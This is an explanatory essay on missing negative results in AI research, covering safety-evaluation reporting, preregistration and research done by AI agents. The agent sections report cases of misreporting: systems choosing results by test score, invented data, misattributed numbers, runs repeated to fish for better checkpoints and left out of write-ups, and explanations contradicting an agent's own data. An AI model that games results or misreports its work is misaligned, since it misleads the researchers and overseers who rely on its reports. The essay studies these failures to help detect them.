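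As a remedy, he proposed that authors who report a failure say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it or a similar model. He proposed no equivalent rule for successes, because researchers usually check whether a success carries over to the next generation of models but rarely recheck a failure. If Reread's developers had tested it only on a small, old model, the conclusion that "rereading does not help filters" could discourage people for years after better models had made the idea worth another try.

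### What developers leave out of safety evaluations

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities and describe the results in model reports, also called system cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the checklist's 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least partly. No report met any of the other seven, which include stating what result would have shown the company's conclusion to be wrong.

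An evaluation can hide an increase in ability. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a test on solving problems in virology laboratories, in which they had to pick one correct answer per question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier version may have stopped distinguishing between good models. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so there is no reason to think OpenAI chose the easier version to conceal the difference.

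In the Gemini case, Google compared the model only with Google's earlier models and gave no human baseline. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was roughly level with them on the others. One of these comparisons is uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. A reader of Google's report would have learned that the model had improved, but not that it performed at about expert level.

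Companies can also leave out half of the necessary tests. A low score on a dangerous task may mean that a model doesn't know the answer, or that it knows but its safeguards make it refuse, in which case it becomes dangerous if the safeguards fail. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, want companies to test each model with and without safeguards, and say that most report only one of the two. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* adds that companies often report high scores without explaining why these still indicate safety, and don't try hard enough to bring out what their models can do. In the usual tuning asymmetry, researchers make a new method look better by barely tuning the baseline they compare it with. Too little effort has the opposite effect here, because it makes a company's own model look less capable and therefore safer.

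None of these cases proves that a company ran a test, disliked the result and suppressed it. The best evidence about motives concerns social effects such as bias and environmental damage. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports released with models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, and interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said of environmental impact that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that developers often evaluate social effects only if doing so helps sell a product, affects business measures or satisfies a regulation.

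Ten interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is, but developers' reports are consistent with it. Their reports on environmental costs became much less detailed after the third quarter of 2023, although the same companies had earlier shown that they could provide the figures. Average detail across all seven topics in the study fell to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 3 in the second quarter of 2025, but rose to 0.66 in the next. Reuel and colleagues also found that outsiders' evaluations were far more detailed than developers' own, scoring 2.64 to 0.77. Their method explains part of this gap, because they found the outside papers by searching for these topics, but gave a developer's report a zero for every topic it left out.

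Companies have also published safety information late. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and told the magazine on April 2 that one was coming, but had not published it a week later. OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after releasing the model. People who used these models right after release did so without that information.

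There are counterexamples. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI used a new framework for reporting misalignment to disclose six incidents in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, including by hiding errors. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic gave more information on some points than OpenAI and Google did, and that the card included results from independent tests by a UK government institute. But some of the card's headline results depended on internal methods that outsiders can't use. A list of disclosed incidents also doesn't show how many others a company decided not to disclose.

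Better documentation alone can't fill that gap. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that gathers published test results and measures how fully developers documented them. The paper warns that companies might present a high completeness score as proof that the evaluation was good.

### Policy based on a filtered record

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) argue in *Reproducibility* that policymakers can't tell reliable findings from unreliable ones in the literature, and so depend on companies that know more than they do. They want researchers to publish negative results so that governments can see the limits of AI as well as its successes.

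Their main precedent comes from economics. In 2010, Reinhart and Rogoff reported that economic growth falls sharply when a country's external debt passes 60% of its annual output. Some governments used the paper to support spending cuts after the financial crisis. Other economists later found missing data and calculation errors, and saw no consistent pattern after correcting them.

The precedent shows that governments can rely on a result nobody has checked. It is weaker evidence about missing negative results, because the fault was in a published analysis. Governments also had other reasons to cut spending, so nobody knows how much the paper influenced them.

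The same uncertainty applies to AI. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Office uses peer-reviewed research when it develops standards, so a distorted literature could affect regulation. To measure the harm, someone would have to show that a missing result changed what officials believed, that this belief changed a rule, and that the rule did worse than the alternative. Nobody appears to have done this for any AI policy.

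The direction of the error is also uncertain. McCaslin and colleagues write that governments need good evaluation evidence to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. Officials might worry too much about agents that pursue rewards if they knew only the headline results from MACHIAVELLI, or too little about virology if they saw only two scores of 59%. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, because they concern different risks and call for different rules.

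### Do safety researchers already share their failures?

One objection is that safety research is a small field where people hear about failures without reading papers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a community concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often friends or partners and exchange information easily. David Krueger, an AI professor, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, and one reason he heard was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. A former OpenAI employee quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research* said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally between companies too.

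Informal sharing probably prevents some waste. DeepMind's informal notes on SAEs, for example, started a substantial debate. But the former employee was talking about breakthroughs, and people may be less eager to share failures. McGreivy knew that a friend had also failed to get physics-informed networks working, but their private knowledge didn't help the hundreds of other people using the method. Students, researchers in other countries and government officials are the least likely to hear about such failures.

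No one seems to have surveyed safety researchers about how often they share failures. At the end of 2024, the publisher Springer Nature surveyed more than 11,000 researchers across the sciences. *What 11,000 researchers said about null results* reports that 85% thought it important to share null results, but only 68% of those who had obtained any had shared them. If safety researchers behave similarly, about a third of those with a null result have never shared one. The proportion might well be smaller, since many safety researchers believe that lives depend on their work.

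Informal sharing is also a poor substitute for criticism from strangers. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape language studies of fifty years ago. Its authors fear that researchers who already worry about rogue AI will read too much into ambiguous behaviour, and that their close community won't correct them. Inside companies, researchers can face the opposite pressure, to play down risks. A former OpenAI employee said that reviewers outside the research team mostly commented on how a paper would look, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. Another said that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

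Many safety researchers doubt that ordinary peer review would help. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviews. Readers on online forums can respond within days, often in detail, but nobody has to, so a paper that attracts no interest may get no scrutiny. *An alignment journal coming soon* announces a planned journal that is meant to combine speed with paid, named reviewers.

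Mukhtar and colleagues found that peer review has also let through many papers that don't say whether the authors tuned their baselines. A reviewer from outside the safety community might question an interpretation that insiders take for granted, but still wouldn't see the nine filter variants that the company discarded.

Reviewers who work inside a company could see its unreported failures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) examines arrangements in which outside evaluators work inside a company, as the evaluation organisation METR has done in pilot projects. It assumes that the evaluators would first give the company their full findings, and it considers public disclosure ranging from none to a detailed report. One option is a clause that lets the company block publication of the findings but requires it to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. Readers would then at least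 know that findings existed and that the company had withheld them.

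## How AI agents report failed experiments

Outside evaluators must negotiate with a company before they can see its unreported failures. When an AI agent does the research, much of the record of failures already exists. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can write and run programs, read the results and choose its next step without waiting for a person. Some agents now take a project from the first idea to a finished paper. The code, logs and abandoned runs remain in the agent's files when the paper is done, unless somebody deletes them.

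If an agent had developed Reread, anyone with access to the agent's folder could count how many settings it tried for Reread and how many for the ordinary filter. They could also find the code-request scores that the paper left out. The agent's transcript, the text it produced while working, might show that it had noticed the losses, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what determined its behaviour.

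Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much logs and code help in finding faults in agent-written research. They asked a language model to detect four kinds of fault, using 200 projects for each kind, half of them faulty. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. For one of the faults, reporting only the runs with the best test results, the added material raised the share of cases it caught from 32% to 67%, with about the same rate of false alarms. The researchers had planted some of the other faults by hand, which may have made those easier to find.

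### Choosing what to report by test score

The same study tested whether two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose results by their test scores. Both systems try several versions of an experiment, then use a language model to pick the most promising one to develop or report. The model has access to the test scores when it chooses.

Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, so that no model could have met it in training, and collected 20 research projects from each system. From each project they took five versions of the experiment that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then made a copy of each set in which they reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that relied on validation scores would pick the same version from both sets. Each system chose ten times from each set:

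| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst version from the original sets, but picked that version about half the time once it had the best test score. A person following the usual rules wouldn't see the test scores before choosing. If they did, they might also hesitate over a version that does well in validation and badly on the test, since it looks broken. The developers of both systems could remove this bias by hiding the test scores from them.

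The ten choices from each set are not independent, so the evidence amounts to 20 projects per system rather than 200 trials. The evidence also comes from 2025 language models, which are much weaker than today's.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues found that the systems changed the data. The researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, so that a sound method should score at most about 80% or 70%. In five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores above these limits, including three of 100%. It had used only part of the supplied data or made up new data, and its papers did not always disclose this.

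However, neither system seemed to pick the metric that made its results look better. When Agent Laboratory could choose between two equally valid metrics, its choice depended mainly on which one the instructions listed first. In 82% of the runs where it chose any datasets, it also took the first four on the list. An agent that reports only one of two metrics may therefore be following the order of a list, rather than hiding a bad result as a person might.

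### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A newer benchmark, *Into the Unknown* (2026), has agents write a follow-up to a published science paper. Scientists at US national laboratories drew the research directions from their own unpublished plans and set the conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted 15 follow-ups in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed a research integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

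*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that most unsupported numbers in agents' papers were misattributed rather than invented. The researchers hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and traced them back to the agents' files. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results, 158 matched the result they were supposed to describe, and 53 had no proper support. Of those 53, 47 did appear in the agent's files but belonged to a different run, metric or experiment. Easily traced numbers were overrepresented in the sample. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed.

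These are some of their examples:

| What the paper reported | What the number was |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's fidelity |
| An average error over three seeds | The error for one seed |
| An overhead in quantum gates of 1.57 times | A running time of 1.57 seconds |

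The remaining six numbers were not in the files, but that doesn't prove the agent made them up. Some came from earlier publications, and an agent can also calculate a number while writing without saving it.

Misattribution can hide a negative result. If an agent reports the baseline's score as its own method's, a method that lost can appear to have tied. Presenting the best seed's result as an average can also hide a loss. But careless mistakes should make the agent's method look worse about as often as they make it look better, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't report how many errors went each way. Their results therefore show that the reporting was unreliable, but not that it was biased towards success.

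They also reanalysed the original integrity check, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had judged every paper four times against a list of criteria. It failed 52% of the items on whether the paper matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced, but only 5% of those on selective reporting and 8% of those on honest baselines. In typical failures, one paper reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. The low rate for selective reporting may partly reflect how hard it is to detect. Even with the logs and code, the model that Luo and colleagues used missed a third of such cases.

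The hand-labelled sample also leaves out whole numbers, because most of them are counts or dates. This excludes false claims such as "ten seeds", so the four-in-five figure does not measure how often agents describe experiments they never ran.

How many papers pass depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rejudge 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Of the 21 papers GPT-6 Astra passed in total, 11 were its own, 6 were by GPT-5.6 Sol (an earlier OpenAI model), and 4 were by Claude Opus 5.5. None of the other six agents' papers passed. GPT-6 Astra may have favored its own papers, but Claude Opus 5.5 also found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's models.

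A program that only checks whether a reported number occurs somewhere in the agent's files catches few errors of this kind. In the labelled samples, it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the result file. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct. But most of the numbers it did not certify were also correct, so a failed check justifies a closer look but does not prove an error.

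### Repeating a run until it wins

InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, provides clearer evidence of hidden selection. Epoch gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to two agents, one running on GPT-5.6 Sol and the other on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Human researchers had recently published a technique that beat the baseline, and neither model had seen it.

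Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's brought a small improvement, about 15% of the human researchers' gain after Epoch adjusted for its slower training and removed the part that came from repeated runs. Both agents had repeatedly trained nearly identical models, which is the best-of-twenty problem with a useless method in place of Reread. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measurements.

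With a human author, readers would have to guess whether this was an oversight, but the transcripts show that both agents had recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which are copies of a model saved during training. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. But they leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or just inconsistent.

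Both write-ups also described their techniques in detail, though the techniques had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they built on. A reader would have found no plainly false statement in either but could still have concluded that the techniques were new and effective. Two agents on one task can't show how common this is, but they do show that current models can repeat runs selectively and omit this from their reports.

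### An excuse that the agent's own numbers contradict

The agents in InnovationEval hid a failure. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) compared agents' explanations of their results with the agents' own data.

His agents worked with a simulated light detector buried in ice. When a fast muon or electron passes by, it produces flashes of light, and the detector records when each photon arrives. The agents had to find a way to tell the two particles apart from these times. The early fraction, which is the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first one, works. It is higher for muons because some of their light reaches the detector directly in a sharp burst, while an electron sets off a shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. Another candidate, the standard deviation of the arrival times, separates the particles at 20 and 25 metres from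 the detector, but hardly at all at 10 metres.

Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the problem 20 times, with four sets of instructions. In one set, he planted the false belief that electrons have the higher early fraction. All five agents that received it rejected it after looking at their data. One of them, in the 19th run, had measured these early fractions:

| Distance | Muons | Electrons |
|---|---|---|
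| 10 metres | 0.365 | 0.170 |
| 20 metres | 0.365 | 0.200 |
| 25 metres | 0.363 | 0.338 |

This agent correctly rejected the planted belief but still chose the spread as its best measure. It argued that the geometry of a muon's track spreads the light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but in its own table the spread at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons. It dismissed the early fraction on the grounds that the direction of the difference between muons and electrons was unreliable, although muons scored higher at all three distances. It also presented the spread as a measure that works at any distance, although the two particles barely differed at 10 metres, where its explanation predicted the largest difference.

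The agent had everything it needed to test this rationale but did not test it. Its willingness to drop the planted belief did not predict how it would treat its own choice. A developer who tested agents for honesty only by planting false beliefs would have given this agent the top score.

Eulig calls such cases "correct answer, wrong mechanism", because the measure works where the agent demonstrated it but the explanation is wrong. The 20 runs divide as follows:

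| What the agent received | Measure that works across distances | No timing measure | Timing measure with stated limits and no wrong explanation | Timing measure with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A five-step procedure, including a list of what could be wrong | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The early fraction and the physics behind it | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both candidate measures and the planted belief | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
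| Total | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Agents without a timing measure mostly counted photons, which did not address Eulig's question. The five-step procedure eliminated wrong explanations, but mainly because four of the five agents gave up on timing.

Three of the four wrong explanations are less clear-cut than the one in the 19th run, where the agent contradicted numbers it had already printed. The agents behind these three misread their data. They counted the photons in the first fifth or quarter of each event's own duration, found that electrons scored higher at 10 metres, and concluded that electrons produce a sharper first burst. Electrons scored higher because their events contained about eight times as many photons, so a few late ones stretched the duration and most of the light fell into the first quarter. A one-nanosecond window on the same data would have shown muons ahead, by 0.37 to 0.17.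 The agents never made that calculation, but they acknowledged that their measure worked only at short distances.

The failure occurred in one of the five runs with the planted belief, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. All the runs used one simulation, and Eulig classified them himself after seeing the results. His evidence supports his claim that the failure exists, and he does not claim that it is common.

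He also ran two older Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, four times each, and found three more cases. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash made an excuse for data that contradicted its claim. It argued that muons always have the larger spread because of their long tracks, but in its own data electrons had the larger spread at 25 metres (8.89 nanoseconds, against 8.04 for muons). The agent reported this, blamed "increased photon scattering", and still called the spread a robust indicator. When Eulig combined many runs, muons had the larger spread at 25 metres, which showed that the reversal was due to chance and that the agent had invented a physical cause for it.

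Eulig suggests testing each explanation by using it to predict the result in a setting that the agent did not use to support it, then checking the prediction in the simulation. This exposed four of the seven wrong explanations. Recalculating the early fraction on the agents' data exposed the other three, but that is possible only when somebody already knows the right measure. He designed both checks after finding the cases, so he can't yet say how many new cases they would catch. An explanation that passes may still be wrong.

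### Agents that gave up their claims

Other agents have dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, first posted in July 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished, human-written papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments. An author of each paper then graded the result.

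One question was about controlling a language model's personality. The agent planned to claim that the traits it trained would carry over to new behaviour, but dropped this after an early test found no effect. Later it gave a rival method the same training budget as its own method, which many human authors in earlier studies failed to do for their baselines. The comparison overturned the paper's new main claim. In its last hours the agent tried one more method, which failed, and it recorded the failure.

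The other question was how to detect that a prediction model is receiving data unlike its training data. This agent's ideas failed one after another, and it decided to write a paper about the failure. When a later experiment seemed to succeed, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. People often skip such checks when a result favors their method.

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and the models' raw output, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions more attractive. Before the study, 7 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick. In five cases a helper agent misreported a result, but the main agent, which had instructions to check the helpers' work, caught the error each time.

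The resulting papers were still poor, and their graders rejected both. The agents had given up their most ambitious ideas within about ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on data shifts, called it "a huge leap" to go from a few failed signals to the conclusion that no useful signal exists. David Africa, who graded the other, thought its results clearly came from choices made after the fact. This seems to conflict with the finding of no cherry-picking, but a researcher can make arbitrary choices along the way without hiding them.

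Negative results as poorly supported as these could lead other researchers to drop good ideas. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report that they had made no progress. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may have pushed one agent towards writing a negative-results paper.

When the researchers repeated the question about data shifts with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. In Epoch's test, the same model searched for lucky runs and didn't disclose that it had done so. Because a model can report selectively in one setting but not in another, a single test can't establish that it reports honestly.

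The difference may lie in the goal. Epoch asked for a method that scored higher than a baseline, so a failure could not count as success. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a good paper, which can be about a failure. This explanation fits both studies, but it is post hoc and nobody has tested it. The studies also used different software around the model, which may also matter. Researchers could test the effect of the goal by giving the same agent the same problem many times and varying only whether a well-documented negative result would count as success.

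### Correcting for selection by replaying the agent

Researchers can rerun an agent from the beginning with no memory of its first attempt, which they can't do with a person. They can use these reruns to measure how much of a reported gain comes from the agent's own choices.

Suppose an agent reports that Reread beats the ordinary filter by 1.5 points. The researchers start a fresh copy of the agent with the same instructions, but replace the scoring program with a sham. Whichever method the agent asks about, the sham returns a score for the ordinary filter with a new seed. Rereading can't help in this version, so any gain the agent reports is the product of luck and selection. They repeat this *n* times and count the number *b* of sham runs in which the agent reports a gain of 1.5 points or more. The probability of such a report from a method that adds nothing is then estimated by

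*p* = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *n*)

The logic is that of a permutation test, except that the researchers repeat the entire search instead of one calculation.

If the agent always compares the best of twenty Reread runs with a single baseline run, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, it will report an average gain of 1.9 points in the sham version. About six in ten sham runs will reach 1.5 points, so a reported gain of 1.5 points is no evidence for rereading. The gain would have to be about 3.7 points for only one sham run in twenty to match it. The researchers don't need to know how the agent selects its results, because every copy does it the same way.

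The sham has to be convincing, since an agent that recognised it might behave differently. The correction covers only the agent's choices. If a person launches ten agents and publishes the best paper, the replay has to include that choice too. Kirgis and colleagues warn of a similar problem when developers submit many AI-written papers to a conference and announce only the acceptances.

The main obstacle is computing time. With *n* replays, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(1 + *n*), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 replays. For one agent in Epoch's test, 19 replays would take 57,000 hours on graphics processors. Replaying only the decision of interest takes much less time. Luo and colleagues ran Agent Laboratory 1,000 times to study how it chose datasets, stopping each run once it had chosen because they had found that it never changed its choice later. Recording the agent's plan before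 it starts would limit selection with less computation, but would not show how much selection had occurred.

### Learning from a literature without failures

Language models learn partly from published papers, so they may also learn the literature's bias toward positive results. In the earlier example of 1,100 ideas, only 38% of the tests seemed to succeed and only 9% of the ideas were any good. But if a model were trained only on the 421 published successes, every idea in its training data would appear to have worked. When its own experiment failed, the model might be too quick to blame a bug. It would also have seen very few examples of how to report a failed experiment.

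The argument is plausible, but the effect may not be large. Models also learn from bug reports, forum posts and code, which are full of things that did not work. Developers then train models further with rewards, and a model that learned to chase high scores at that stage could inflate its results even if it had read a balanced literature. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied also count against the argument, because they abandoned their ideas too quickly and wrote negative papers unprompted.

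Nobody seems to have tested the argument directly, and Chauhan's estimate of the bias that AI research systems add did not cover training. To test the argument, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one on published papers alone and one on the same papers plus a large collection of documented failures. They would then give both copies experiments that are bound to fail and compare the reports. They would first need the collection of failures, which is hard to assemble for the same reason the bias exists.

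## Rules that bind authors before they see results

Journals could collect failures by accepting papers before anyone knows the results. Some have done this since 2013 through a format called the registered report. Authors first submit their question, methods and analysis plan. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the outcome, provided the authors do the work as agreed. Afterwards, reviewers check only whether they kept to the plan and interpreted the results responsibly. In *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor*, the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes the format, counted 295 journals offering it, most of them in neuroscience and the social sciences.

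A registered report on Reread would have to include the code requests and the short questions, because the plan would list all five datasets. Its authors could still guess why Reread lost, but readers would see that the guess came after the results. Reviewers could also ask before the experiment that the ordinary filter get forty tries, when the authors don't yet know whether this would keep Reread from winning. The main drawback is that reviewing the plan can delay the research by months, when a competitor can test the same idea in a week.

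### What registered reports change

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers that test hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but in only 44% of the registered reports.

Researchers chose which format to use, so this was not the controlled test that *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* calls it. People who choose registered reports may be unusually careful. They may also save the format for risky ideas, or for rechecking famous findings they doubt, because they know the journal will publish a failure. Any of these would lower the share of positive results even if the format did nothing. Scheel and colleagues claim only that less publication bias and fewer false positives are a plausible factor in the difference.

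The 96% success rate in standard papers is good reason to suspect bias, even without the comparison to registered reports. A study with a power of 0.8 misses one real effect in five, so if every hypothesis in psychology were true, about 80% of such studies would succeed. To raise that to 96% of published studies, researchers would have to leave five in six of the failures unpublished, or turn four in five of them into successes through flexible analysis. Scheel and colleagues counted partly supported hypotheses as positive, which explains some of the excess. But many hypotheses are false and many studies have less power than 0.8, which makes 96% harder to explain. We can't tell from the comparison how much of this bias registered reports remove.

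A more closely matched comparison in sport and exercise science found a smaller gap. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covers ten registered reports and 59 ordinary articles from the same journals and years. The results supported the first hypothesis in 70% of the registered reports and 86% of the ordinary articles, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.095). Across all hypotheses, the shares supported were 54% and 79%, a statistically significant difference. However, the 41 hypotheses in the registered reports came from ten papers, so they are not 41 independent pieces of evidence.

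A randomised trial could separate the effect of registered reports from the habits of the researchers who choose them. The Center for Open Science describes one in *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports*. Participating researchers get early access to data from a survey of about 240,000 people in 22 countries. The organisers randomly assign these researchers to write either a registered report or an ordinary preregistration, which is a recorded plan that no journal reviews. The trial was still enrolling researchers in 2025, and no results seem to have appeared. Because both groups must write a plan, the trial can measure the effect of review and guaranteed publication, but not of planning itself. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of the research in psychology, still found the evidence limited.

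Machine learning conferences might find a smaller commitment easier to adopt. *The Registered Revisions Project*, from the same organisation, is testing a rule for cases where reviewers request new data or analyses. Authors write a plan for the extra work, and if the journal approves the plan, it accepts the paper before they carry it out. Reviewers in machine learning often ask for another baseline, and authors whose paper depends on beating it have a reason to tune it badly. Under this rule, the paper would still be accepted if the baseline won. A 2025 pilot randomised 24 manuscripts at seven journals, none of them in machine learning. It showed that journals can run the procedure, but only five manuscripts reached a final decision, too few to measure its effect.

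### Preregistration in machine learning

Ordinary preregistration takes less work because authors only have to post a dated plan, but it also seems to change less. In a comparison of 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, the share of positive results was 69% in the first group and 68% in the second. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116. A plan makes it easier to catch authors who change their hypothesis, but a journal can still reject a negative result, and authors can still choose not to publish it.

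Machine learning researchers have tried the stronger version, in which reviewers accept a plan. *The pre-registration experiment*, the proposal for a NeurIPS workshop, criticized the field for rewarding only positive results. A second NeurIPS workshop followed in 2021, and its proposal instructed reviewers to assess the authors' arguments and experimental design instead of comparing scores.

A volume from the first workshop, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2021), appeared seven months after the event, and its publisher, PMLR, lists 23 papers in it. A volume from the second workshop followed, with a *Preface* by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues (2022). But Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, wrote that the workshops did not seem to have led to publications yet.

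No written count of how the experiments ended seems to exist, though the *Opening remarks* (2021) at the second workshop included a summary of earlier papers' positive and negative results. The titles don't help much, since "Keypoints-aware Object Detection" would suit a success or a failure. Somebody could read the 23 papers and count the negative results in a few days. The count would describe only researchers who had volunteered for the format, but it would be better evidence about machine learning than anything from psychology.

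Søgaard and colleagues present the arguments about preregistration as a dialogue between a critic and a defender. The defender argues that authors need to preregister only the tests they present as confirming a hypothesis. This is a reply to the common objection that nobody can plan exploratory work. The critic's example is a 2019 study of a language model trained on many languages. The study found that the model transferred knowledge best between languages with similar structures, and the critic doubts that the researchers could have known beforehand which comparisons would matter. Under the defender's rule, Reread's developers could explore their old data as much as they liked, notice that Reread does well on long texts, and preregister one test of that idea.

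This reply depends on getting new data. A clinical trial starts when the first patient enters it, so anyone can check that the plan came earlier. Language researchers mostly use datasets that have been public for years, so they can preregister an experiment they have already run. The critic concludes that each dataset would be good for only one preregistered study. The defender welcomes this because it would encourage people to make new test sets. For Reread, it means collecting new long requests after posting the plan.

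Strict rules can also backfire. In another of the critic's examples, two researchers, Ann and Bob, expect the same method to win, but it loses. Ann reports that a rival method won but pretends she had predicted it. Bob keeps looking for datasets until he finds some on which his favourite wins. Ann's paper misrepresents what she predicted, but it describes the methods more accurately than Bob's. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that researchers should be free to relabel a planned test as exploratory, which would let Ann publish the same result honestly.

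*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) lists questions that researchers could answer in advance for different kinds of NLP study. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) provides a two-phase template for machine learning in general. Before training, researchers record the question, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. They are then free to experiment until they have tuned the model. Before evaluating it on the test data, they record the final model, its settings and seeds, the computing budget, any changes of plan, and whether they have already looked at the test data.

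The first phase matters because researchers can make a problem look easy by choosing how to pose it. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be right almost 100% of the time, because hardly any posts do. With the same data, a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could report only the first, as a success.

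Six doctoral students tried the template in a 90-minute exercise on predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several would probably have tried two versions of the problem and kept the better one if the template had not made them commit to one. One student promised to fill in missing answers with the average, and kept to that plan even after deciding that the most common answer would work better. When asked what they would do if the test score was lower than expected, three of the six described steps that involved going back to the test data. Six students are too few to show how well the template works, but their answers suggest that even trained researchers may need its rule about test data.

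The template would not stop researchers from tuning their own model more than the baselines. It has questions about which baselines they will use and how they trained their own model, but none about how hard they tuned the baselines. Reread's developers could give Reread forty tuning tries and the ordinary filter only one, and still answer every question truthfully.

### Experiments on AI agents

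Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, extends the idea to studies in which language models take the place of human participants, for example in economic games or moral dilemmas. Many tests of whether a model behaves safely have the same form. Vaccaro lists 31 choices that a researcher could adjust until the expected result appears:

| Stage | Number of choices | Examples |
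|---|---|---|
| Choosing the agent | 5 | Model family, version, temperature |
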